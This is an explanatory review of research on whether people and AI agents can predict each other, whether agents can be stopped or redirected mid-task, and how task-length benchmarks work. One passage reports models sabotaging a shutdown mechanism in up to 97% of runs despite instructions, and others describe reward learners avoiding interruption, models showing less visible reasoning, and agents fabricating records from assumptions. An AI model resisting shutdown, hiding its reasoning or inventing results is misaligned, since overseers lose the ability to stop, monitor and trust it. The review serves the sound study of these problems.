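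In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes the reasoning they do show a less complete guide to what they are doing. A legibility test that relies on visible reasoning would have to be repeated for each new model, and it should score readers against a record of the agent's actions. If it scores them against the agent's own account instead, a reader who believes a false account will get full marks.

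## Can people and AI agents predict each other's actions?

People are only moderately good at predicting what an AI system will do, and the system's explanations raise their confidence more than their accuracy. AI systems can predict some of what people do in simple settings, but using these predictions has not reliably made them better partners. Most experiments test only whether one side can predict the other, not the reverse, and many use a language model in place of the person. Studies of cooperative games use human players but have mostly asked them how predictable a partner seemed, without testing whether they could predict its actions.

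### Do people know when an AI system will succeed?

Anyone who gives a task to an AI system is betting that it can do the task. A tester can ask the person beforehand how likely the system is to succeed, then check whether the person gave higher chances to the tasks it completed than to those it failed. The tester can also check whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the system succeeds on about 90% of the tasks to which the person gave a 90% chance. Suppose a manager has an agent summarise ten reports and gives it a 90% chance on each. If nine summaries are right, her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but she can't use them to decide which summary to check.

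In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form expectations about a language model's performance. Participants said how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their forecast. They collected 18,972 of these judgements and trained a small language model on them to estimate what people would expect of eight models, from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4.

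People's expectations can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is better on any fixed test. But someone who sees it solve a hard problem may assume it can do all of mathematics, and use it for single-variable problems that it gets wrong. Similarly, in the survey, people who saw Llama-2 70B solve an economics problem became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it got wrong.

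To compare the eight models, Vafa and colleagues calculated

score = (sum of *b* over right answers + *α* × sum of (1 − *b*) over wrong answers) ÷ (number of right answers + *α* × number of wrong answers)

Here *b* is an estimate of how likely people would think the model is to answer correctly, and *α* is how much a wrong answer matters relative to a right one. With *α* = 1, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 scored highest at 0.569 and Alpaca lowest at 0.466. With *α* = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 compared with 0.379.

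Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. However, the second gap is tiny. With *α* = 99, wrong answers make up nearly all of the score, so these figures mean that people would have given either model just over a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. The evidence that people expect too much on such questions is therefore stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the models.

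### Do explanations help people foresee the next answer?

A model's explanation should help people predict what it will do in similar cases. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim, so the explanation is misleading if the model says they don't.

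In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation of the answer they had seen and then with it. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Better displays of an agent's work also raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy.

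Results varied much more with the type of question. Without an explanation, people predicted correctly 82% of the time when the new question changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption, which is worse than guessing. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

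A larger study found a clearer benefit, but with language models making the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the answers for slightly different patients. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed:

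normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. For the people in Hong and Roth's study, the same formula gives (0.634 − 0.614) ÷ (1 − 0.614), or about 5%. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that people use explanations less well. But language models may not be good substitutes for people in this test. When Hong and Roth gave a model the same questions as their participants, its yes/no predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time.

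Between 5% and 15% of the explanations in the larger study led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

The benefit may also depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help five predictor models. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

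Even a perfect explanation can't make a model fully predictable if its behavior varies from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs. If an agent makes the same choice in only 80% of runs, nobody can predict that choice correctly more than 80% of the time on average. Testers should therefore run the agent several times to estimate this limit before attributing wrong predictions to the forecaster.

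### Predicting the next move

Partners also need to predict each other's next actions, which is different from judging whether an answer will be right. Few studies seem to have people forecast the next step of a current AI agent doing real work. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes close, using a simple game in which a player moves around a grid and carries coloured blocks. Twenty-five people watched 20 moves by a human player and predicted the next five. In a separate study, people did the same for players controlled by short computer programs.

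The researchers also built an AI method, called ROTE, to make the same predictions. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes many short programs that could have produced the moves so far.
2. The method gives more weight to the programs that fit those moves best.
3. It runs the most likely programs to forecast the next moves.

ROTE's overall accuracy was not significantly different from people's, whether the player was a person or a program. ROTE did better on repetitive rules such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at anticipating a player who was patrolling the grid clockwise or collecting all the pink blocks in a corner. Both ROTE and the people were only watching, though, so neither had to adjust their own moves to the player's.

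How accurately less artificial behaviour can be predicted depends heavily on how finely a tester divides up the possible actions. *COGENT* (2026) describes a system that simulates computer users. In recordings of people at work, the system predicted the exact next action 59.8% of the time and the type of action, such as a click or typing, 84.1% of the time.

A percentage of this kind also needs a baseline. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an AI agent forecast how its user would respond to its reports when deciding whether to delegate. It was right 66.7% of the time, but would have been right 73.0% of the time if it had made the best single forecast in every situation.

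### Does predicting a partner make an AI agent a better one?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and intend. When both partners have it, each can adjust to what the other seems to be thinking. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether giving an AI agent this ability helps a team. A person and an agent running on GPT-4o mini made burgers together in a small virtual kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where they could easily get in each other's way or prepare the same order twice.

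Each of the 68 participants played six games with the agent. In three of them, the agent had an extra module that regularly reviewed the person's actions, wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as preparing bread first, and suggested how the agent should adapt. Participants were also split into four groups, in which both partners could send messages, only the person could, only the agent could, or neither could.

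The module did not significantly change the team's best score. Across the four groups, the average change ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 4, on scores of roughly 160 to 180. But when the agent had the module, people agreed more strongly that it understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation. Teams that could not communicate scored highest, and many people said that messages were hard to send or follow while cooking.

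In an earlier check with a rule-based partner, the average score was 115.5 without the module and 136 with it. One explanation is that a program keeps the same habits, so a description of them stays correct, whereas people change theirs. However, Zhang and colleagues ran only ten games with each version, and scores varied so much between games that the difference could be due to chance. They also didn't score the module's descriptions for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the agent predicted people poorly or predicted them well but made poor use of those predictions.

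The commentary *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argued from the result that researchers should stop giving AI systems isolated tests of mind-reading and study how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour during a project. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) did separate the effect of seeing a partner from the effect of predicting it, but with language models in both roles. One controlled a robot and the other a simulated human, and the two shared household chores without exchanging messages.

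The researchers tested four models, each with and without a view of what the partner was doing, and with and without shared knowledge of where objects were. In 15 of the 16 combinations, agents were less successful when asked to predict the partner's next action before choosing their own. Seeing what the partner was doing, however, reduced wasted effort for every model. The instructions to predict also included a list of the partner's possible actions, so the extra text may have caused some of the drop in success. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026, and stronger ones may predict better.

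Szlatincsán and colleagues also separated anticipating an action from recognizing one already under way. Under a lenient score, an agent gets credit for "predicting" that its partner will pick up an apple even if the partner is already doing so. They therefore added a strict score that gives credit only for predicting the partner's next action. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models named the wrong type of next action more than half the time.

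### Why scores with copies can mislead

Developers often train game-playing agents through self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. This can prepare the agent poorly for a human partner, because copies can rely on habits that no stranger would know. In the card game Hanabi, two players place cards in order without seeing their own hands, and each can give the other only a few restricted hints. Two copies might learn to treat a hint about red cards as a signal to discard the oldest card. They would score well together, but a human partner would take the hint literally.

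*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes games of Hanabi that agents played with copies of themselves and with a pool of unrelated agents. A perfect score in Hanabi is 25.

| Agent | With a copy | With unrelated agents |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 |
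| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 |

Some of the fall is due to weak players in the pool, including RandomBot, which moved at random. But the scores with copies are all within three points of each other and are a poor guide to how well the agents do with a stranger. In the matching task, copies of GPT-5 also did far better with each other than with people.

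Training with more varied partners can help an agent work with people. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) tested two agents with 59 human partners in the game Overcooked. One agent had trained by ordinary self-play, and the other had trained with copies of itself that received different rewards for jobs such as delivering dishes. Teams with the second agent delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, one chef did all the jobs whose rewards had varied, so the training added little useful variety.

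People may dislike a partner that does well with unrelated AI agents. In the Hanabi study, 241 people each played with two of eight agents and rated them on qualities such as teamwork, trust and predictability. Any-Play and Other-Play had the best scores with unrelated agents but received low ratings, while the Off-Belief agents received some of the highest. The level 1 Off-Belief agent avoids private conventions and relies on what the game reveals, which may make it easier for a stranger to follow.

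The table gives the correlation between an agent's scores and people's ratings of it:

| Type of score | Including RandomBot | Excluding RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| With human partners | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| With a copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| With separately trained versions of the same agent | n/a | 0.23 |
| With unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Siu and colleagues emphasise that an agent's scores with other AI agents can predict its ratings better than its scores with people do. With RandomBot included, this is true of scores with copies of the agent and, by a small margin, of scores with unrelated agents. Without RandomBot, it is true only of scores with separately trained versions of the agent, which exist for only five of the agents. The more reliable finding is that no type of score predicted the ratings well.

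People particularly disliked plainly bad moves, such as playing a card that the available information showed to be unplayable. Participants could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after the AI had played a card, the card was known to be unplayable 43% of the time. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a playable card in one more of every hundred moves would lower an agent's rating by 9 points out of 35. This is an extrapolation, because only RandomBot made that mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves.

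### Do people prefer partners they can control?

In a second Overcooked experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez gave 116 people three versions of the agent that had trained with varied partners. Settings could encourage or discourage delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. Participants chose the settings before the round in one version, saw them but couldn't change them in another, and couldn't see them in the third. The table compares ratings of the first two versions with ratings of the third on a 21-point scale, after adjusting for the team's score. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

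| Rating | Visible settings | Chosen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76* | +2.09* |
| Effective | +0.39 | +1.55* |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 | +1.39* |

Seeing the partner's settings seems to have been enough to make it feel predictable, while choosing them also made it feel more effective and enjoyable. Participants most often picked the controllable partner for a final round. They rated a partner lower if it seemed to ignore its settings, especially when they had chosen those settings themselves.

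In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people will give up points for predictability, but participants may just have liked a clear division of labour. The experiment recorded how predictable the partner felt to participants, who did not have to forecast its next move.

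### A proposal for scoring both directions

The household study scored both partners' forecasts while they worked together, but both partners were language models. None of these studies does the same for a person and an AI agent. Researchers could pause a shared task at random moments and ask each partner privately for the probability of each action the other might take next. As in the household study's strict scoring, only actions begun after the pause would count.

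For a choice between two actions, the error of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given to one action and what happened, counted as 1 if the partner took that action and 0 otherwise. The tester would compare each partner's average error with that of a simple baseline, which always forecasts how often the other partner takes each action overall:

skill = 1 − (partner's average error ÷ baseline's average error)

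Suppose an agent asks for permission on half of its steps. The baseline always predicts 50%, so its error is 0.5² = 0.25. A person who always assigns 80% probability to the correct action has an error of 0.2² = 0.04 and a skill of 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.25 = 0.84. A forecaster whose error equals the baseline's has a skill of zero.

The tester should report the person's and the agent's prediction scores separately. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but in the first pair only one partner can predict the other well. Making forecasts could also disturb the work, as it did in the household study. A separate copy of the agent could make the agent's forecasts, and the tester could run some sessions without pauses to measure how much the questions distract people.

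A useless agent can be perfectly predictable. Siu and colleagues mention a Hanabi partner that discards on every turn. This agent would not score well on the skill formula, because the baseline also predicts it perfectly, which leaves no room for improvement. But an agent that alternates between discarding and giving the same pointless hint would score well. The baseline would assign each action a 50% probability, while a person would soon spot the pattern and reach a skill close to 1.

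Predictability alone therefore can't measure how good a partner is. A tester would also have to report how well the pair did the task, and compare predictability only between agents that achieve similar results. To find out whether predictability itself helps, an experiment could keep the agent the same, show people its next move in half of the sessions, and check whether the pairs do better in those sessions. Knowing the next discard might help a person work around the useless agent, but the pair would still do badly.

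A good partner can also be hard to predict because it finds an option the person has missed. Siu and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake but proved decisive. In a cooperative game, an agent that made such a move could lose its partner's trust. Siu and colleagues suggest that developers either train agents to avoid these moves or have them explained to people in advance. Explaining them keeps the good move, and a test could allow for this by asking the person to predict the agent's action after it has announced its plan.

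## Can an AI agent be interrupted and redirected partway through a task?

AI agents can often take in a change partway through a task, but they sometimes carry on with part of the old request. In the main test of this, the best agent met the user's updated request in just over half of the tasks. Few studies check how the same agent does when it gets the full request at the start, so it is often unclear how much the interruption itself hurts performance. In those that do, the loss ranges from none to more than half of a model's accuracy. Agents also have to decide when to interrupt a person. Language models that can interrupt each other tend to do so too early unless researchers train them to wait.

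### Stopping, changing course and resisting

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel in Lyon and then realises that her conference is in Lille. She could tell the agent to stop, or to look in Lille instead. An agent might follow one of these instructions well and the other badly. Some researchers also use "interruptible" for a different property, that the agent has no incentive to avoid being stopped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) combines several of these ideas, calling an agent interruptible if its operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and if the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.

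Stopping on command is the easiest of these to test. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent runs one or two commands and is then ordered to halt while it still has work left. The order appears either as a message in the conversation or in the output of the agent's own command. The tester counts any commands the agent runs after the order and checks whether its final message mentions the order. The tester also runs the task without the order, to confirm that the agent would otherwise have kept going.

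Telling an AI agent to stop doesn't guarantee that it will. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The Singapore Consensus recommends stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning. Stopping can also leave a job half done, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends pairing these mechanisms with a safe way to resume.

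In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the incentive to resist interruption. An agent that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that they call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act in a way that would eventually be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, has this property under certain conditions on how the agent explores. The definition concerns what an agent learns over time, so meeting it doesn't show whether an agent looking for hotels in Lyon will switch successfully to Lille. That is a question of directability, the subject of most of the recent experiments.

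### Changing a web task partway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced a benchmark called InterruptBench. It uses 165 tasks on test websites that include a shop, a map and a forum. For each task, a language model rewrote the original request so that it was incomplete or wrong, and wrote a later message that put it right. There are three kinds of message:

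- **Addition:** the user supplies a missing detail, such as the starting point of a journey.
- **Revision:** the user corrects a mistake, such as the wrong date.
- **Retraction:** the user drops a condition, such as an unnecessary filter on a search.

The rewritten request and the later message together mean the same as the original request, so the original answer still applies. The researchers let the agent work on the rewritten request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed this run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth.

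The main measure is a success curve:

SR(*k*) = tasks completed within *k* actions after the interruption ÷ all tasks

Suppose an agent is interrupted during five tasks. It completes four of them 3, 8, 8 and 15 actions after the interruption and never completes the fifth. SR(10), the share of tasks completed within 10 actions of the interruption, is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%, and SR(15) is 80%. The curve therefore shows both how often and how quickly an agent adapts.

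Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did best of the six models. For additions, it completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 further actions and 55% within 30, so most of its successes came soon after the message. Mistral Large 3 completed only 23% within 30 actions.

Zou and colleagues also scored runs in which the user never sent the message. They marked these runs against the final request, which the agent had not seen in full. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks Opus completed:

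| Change | With and without the message | Only with it | Only without it | Total with it | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 21 | 70 | 1 | 91 | 22 |
| Revision | 3 | 86 | 1 | 89 | 4 |
| Retraction | 44 | 41 | 6 | 85 | 50 |

For additions, the message turned 70 failures into successes and one success into a failure. This is good evidence that Opus used what the user told it. The evidence is weaker for retractions, because Opus completed 50 tasks without learning that the user had dropped a condition. Every message was supposed to change the correct answer, but many of the dropped conditions apparently didn't affect Opus's result.

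The comparison can't show whether the interruption did any harm, because the uninterrupted agent lacked information it needed. Measuring the harm would require a third set of runs in which the agent got the full request at the start. Zou and colleagues report no such runs, although the original requests were available. For example, being interrupted for an addition reduced the number of tasks Opus completed by only 4 if it would have completed 95 with the full request, but by 49 if it would have completed 140.

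One example shows an agent failing to adapt. The user asks how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the journey starts from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's search form and reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and calculates both routes again. An agent working on a website has to correct what it has already entered as well as its plan.

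### Several interruptions

In another test, the first request was incomplete, partly wrong and too restrictive, and the user could send up to three messages to fix it. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message supplied information that the agent needed, so these results don't mean that agents benefit from interruptions themselves.

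A more useful comparison is between agents that got all the information in different numbers of messages. After three messages, an agent knew as much as it did after the one message in the earlier test, and the 165 tasks were the same. The table shows how many each model completed:

| Model | One addition | One revision | One retraction | Three mixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 69 |
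| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 68 | 64 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 | 61 | 62 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 49 | 43 | 49 | 34 |
| Qwen3 | 44 | 43 | 47 | 39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 29 | 32 | 23 |

Opus, DeepSeek and Mistral seem to have done worse with three messages than with one, while Haiku and Sonnet did about equally well with either. The number of interruptions may not be the only reason those three did worse. The first request in the three-message test was also further from what the user wanted, so the agent may have had more work to undo.

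Interruptions might also do more harm when they come later. Zou and colleagues varied the timing, but their results can't show whether this is true. The published figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four interruption positions on every website, which suggests a copying error.

### What does the interruption itself cost?

*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. The researchers tested small models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They split each question into parts, which the user added while the model was working. For example, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, then asks how many countries that team has played in. Some models found the evidence for the new question but still answered the earlier one, which the researchers call answer-target anchoring.

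The table shows how often two models gave the right final answer when given the same kind of problem in three ways. The first column averages results from the same four question sets, though the questions themselves may differ.

| Model | One combined question | All parts at the start | Parts added during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34% | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41% | 34.3% | 36.6% |

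Qwen2.5-3B scored 23 points lower in the last column than in the first. About 17 of those points were lost when the question was split into parts, even though the model saw all the parts at the start. Qwen3-4B did slightly better when the parts arrived during the search. Much of these models' apparent difficulty with interruptions therefore comes from having to answer a chain of questions.

Training can help with both. After Thakur and colleagues trained the models on searches that included interruptions, accuracy in the interrupted setting rose to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 44.6% for Qwen3-4B, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

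*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a similar design for software. The user gives all the requirements at the start, adds them in stages, or adds them in stages while also reporting problems. The starting code, final requirements and checks are the same in all three cases. Working in stages could help an agent because it can deal with one requirement before it gets the next. A test should therefore allow for a gain as well as a loss.

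A tester can also look for signs that an agent is still pursuing the old goal. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) defines staleness as the share of failed runs in which the agent's result would have been right for the old request, counting only runs where the correct answer changed. If an agent fails 20 such runs and 8 of its results fit the old request, its staleness is 40%. The other 12 failures may have had nothing to do with the change. The paper also measures how many turns an agent needs to adapt, but only for runs that succeed. An agent that adapts only in easy cases can therefore look fast, so the tester also has to report how often it succeeds after a change.

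### Keeping the work that is still good

A good partner changes only what it needs to. If the woman with the conference in Lille had told the agent to stay under €150 a night, it should keep to that limit in the new city. An agent that starts again from nothing might find a suitable hotel but waste time, or book a second room without cancelling the first. Success rates alone don't show these problems, so *SWE-Shift* (2026) checks whether a coding agent both meets the current requirements and preserves work that is still valid. In some of its tasks, the agent isn't told about the change and has to discover that a colleague has edited the code.

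*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related problem. In its 200 tasks, a main agent gives parts of the job to helper agents and keeps working while it waits for their results. A result can make earlier work out of date without warning. For example, if one helper reports that the code has passed its tests and another then changes the code, someone has to run the tests again.

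The researchers gave the main agent its helpers' results either one at a time while it worked or all together once the helpers had finished. Average success was 29.7% when the results arrived together and 26.0% when they arrived during the work. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 42.3% to 38.2%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 41.3% to 38.8%. The differences are small, but all nine agents did worse when the results arrived during the work.

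Agents may have lost some of these points by acting too soon rather than by handling an interruption badly. In one task, two agents started before any report had arrived and made up records from their own assumptions. In another, the main agent gave its final answer while a helper still had files the main agent needed.

To measure the response to a result separately from success on the whole task, the researchers calculated

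score = 100 × (process + outcome) ÷ 2

The process score is the average of up to four measures: whether the agent made the necessary changes, kept valid work, avoided prohibited changes and repeated the necessary checks. The outcome score measures whether the final state was right. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but it never properly checked the revised version. No changes were prohibited in this task, so its process score was (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67. The final proposal was right, so the outcome score was 1 and the overall score was 83.3.

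Most runs went worse than this one. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average, at 45.1. The agents averaged only 8.6 when a helper sent the same report twice, even though the main agent should usually have left its work unchanged. However, an agent also scored zero if it finished before the report arrived, so the low scores don't all come from bad responses.

Instructing agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result helps only a little. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with three agents, the agents' scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they needed 7.5% to 10.2% more calls to the model.

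Voice assistants have a similar problem, because people often speak without wanting to change anything. An assistant that treated every sound as a new instruction would be easy to interrupt but tiresome to talk to. It should finish its sentence when the listener says "uh-huh", but change the booking when the listener says "sorry, I meant Tuesday". *IHBench* (2026) tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, including both fillers and corrections.

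### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A user may also want to step in while a model is still writing out its reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this with mathematics and programming problems. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, inserted a message, and measured how often the model then gave the right answer:

*A*ᵢ(*X*) = Pr(*a*′ = *a*\* | *X*, *i*)

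Here *X* is how far through its reasoning the model was, *i* is the message, *a*′ is the model's answer after the interruption, and *a*\* is the correct answer. If a correction comes 90% of the way through the reasoning on 100 problems and the model gets 40 right, its accuracy at that point is 0.4.

The researchers tried three kinds of message and found a typical failure with each:

| Message | Failure | What the model does |
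|---|---|---|
| Answer now | Reasoning leakage | Continues reasoning inside its answer, which can be up to ten times as long |
| Answer faster | Panic | Stops reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer |
| The problem has changed | Self-doubt | Doubts the correction and continues with the old problem |

Panic reduced accuracy by up to 30% on the harder problems. Corrections to the problem reduced accuracy by up to 60%, and the losses were largest when the corrections came late, after the model had done most of its reasoning on the old version.

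A tester who looks only at accuracy can easily miss reasoning leakage. In programming problems, models continued their reasoning in code comments, so a user who had asked for an immediate answer still had to wait for it.

The comparison behind the 60% figure is sound. Each correction turned an altered problem back into the original, so the researchers could compare the result with an uninterrupted run on the original. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they also gave them the altered problems without the corrections. The models almost never produced the original answers.

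The researchers inserted the correction directly into the model's reasoning and followed it with a few sentences in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." These added sentences reduced self-doubt and removed the loss of accuracy on two easier sets of mathematics problems, but a gap remained on competition mathematics and programming.

Self-doubt can be reasonable when an instruction suddenly appears in the middle of a model's reasoning, because someone other than the user may have put it there. A model that followed any text presented as the user's would be easy to redirect but also easy to hijack. When Wu and colleagues sent the correction as an ordinary user message instead, models did better than with the bare insertion, though slightly worse than with the added sentences. Part of the problem may therefore be where the correction appears.

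Whether an agent can be interrupted partway through a task affects how far the results apply to everyday tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that current agents force users to choose between waiting for a result that may be wrong and throwing away the progress made. Some tools already avoid this choice. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that accepts a message at any time and adds it to the conversation before the model's next step, without cancelling the work in progress. Because the message never appears in the middle of the model's reasoning, the model is less likely to treat its source as suspect. However, the model keeps working on the old request until the current step ends.

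The choice of models is another limit. The main results come from three models that anyone can download and run, with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS panicked more often (52.8%) than the 20-billion one (30.7%). But outsiders can't edit the reasoning of the leading commercial models, so Wu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on them. Instead, they turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thinking as part of its answer. All three failures appeared, but the model was much less capable this way than in normal use.

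### When should an agent interrupt a person?

An agent may need to interrupt a person to ask a question, report a problem or suggest something useful. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) points out that the downside of interrupting a developer depends on what the developer is doing, how urgent the matter is, and how hard it is to get back to work. According to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on computer assistants already weighed the value of acting against the disruption it would cause.

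The choice is often between interrupting now and waiting for a natural break. Let *N* be the cost of interrupting now, *B* the cost of interrupting at the next break, and *D* the expected cost of the delay. Interrupting now is better when

*D* > *N* − *B*

Suppose a developer is in the middle of a difficult repair. She would lose 10 minutes if the agent interrupted her now, but only 2 if it waited until her next break. If the delay would lead to about 5 minutes of extra work, the agent should wait, because that is less than the 8 minutes she would save. If the agent has found that the company's website is charging customers the wrong price, it should tell her immediately.

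To make this choice well, an agent has to be able to estimate these downsides, and models don't seem to judge the right moment well without training. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) tested this with language models talking to each other. The speaker sent its message in short pieces, and the listener could interrupt after each one. The tasks included playing a guessing game and scheduling a meeting.

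Listeners that had only been told they could interrupt did so too early. In the scheduling task, they cut in after the first piece 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had about four pieces. They then had to ask for what they had missed, so the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to 15. In the guessing game, GPT-4o usually rated its understanding as good or complete even when its guess was wrong.

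The researchers then trained listeners on examples of good and bad moments to interrupt. They counted a moment as good if interrupting reduced the total amount of text without making the pair less successful. The trained listeners, called HandRaiser, reduced total text by 32.2% overall and did at least as well at the tasks.

However, asking the speaker to be concise achieved about three quarters of this saving in the guessing game and about 95% in a debating task. Averaged over different speakers and listeners, conversations in the guessing game took 374 tokens (short pieces of text) with ordinary messages, 302 with concise ones and 278 with HandRaiser. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be better at judging when they have heard enough.

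When one model interrupts another mid-sentence, at worst some text is wasted, but an interrupted person may lose their train of thought. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore limits how much of the user's attention an agent can use over a whole task. It compares agents that interrupt equally often, and also agents whose interruptions are equally burdensome, as judged by people. Both comparisons are useful because three requests to confirm a date take much less effort than three requests to read a long document.

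There may also be more than one good moment to speak. Many tests mark a single correct point in a conversation, and the conversation is often written by a language model. *When Should AI Chime In?* uses unscripted group chats, and the participants judge when a given contribution would have been welcome. It accepts several answers and treats lasting disagreement between participants as informative. Because the contribution is fixed, the test measures only timing, not whether an agent can come up with something useful to say.

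An agent in a group conversation should sometimes stay silent, because pointing out every error immediately might make the conversation harder for everyone else, even if the agent is right each time. *ProACT* (2026) tests whether an agent steps in when a misunderstanding is developing and stays silent when the group is making progress or already sorting out the problem.

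## What do benchmarks of autonomous task length measure, and what do they leave out?

Benchmarks of autonomous task length measure how difficult a task an AI agent can complete alone when its instructions contain everything it needs. The agent has nobody to ask, and nobody changes the request, so these benchmarks leave out grounding, repair and interruption by design. Records of real use show that people and agents regularly interrupt each other, especially on harder tasks. It is less clear whether stronger agents will need less of this contact. Staff at one AI company stepped in less often as their agent improved, but an agent that works alone for longer can also do more work based on an early misunderstanding.

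### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, runs the best-known benchmark of this kind. It chose to measure task length because, as it explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

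1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on each task. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task alone, normally six times, and a program marks the results.
3. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives an even chance.

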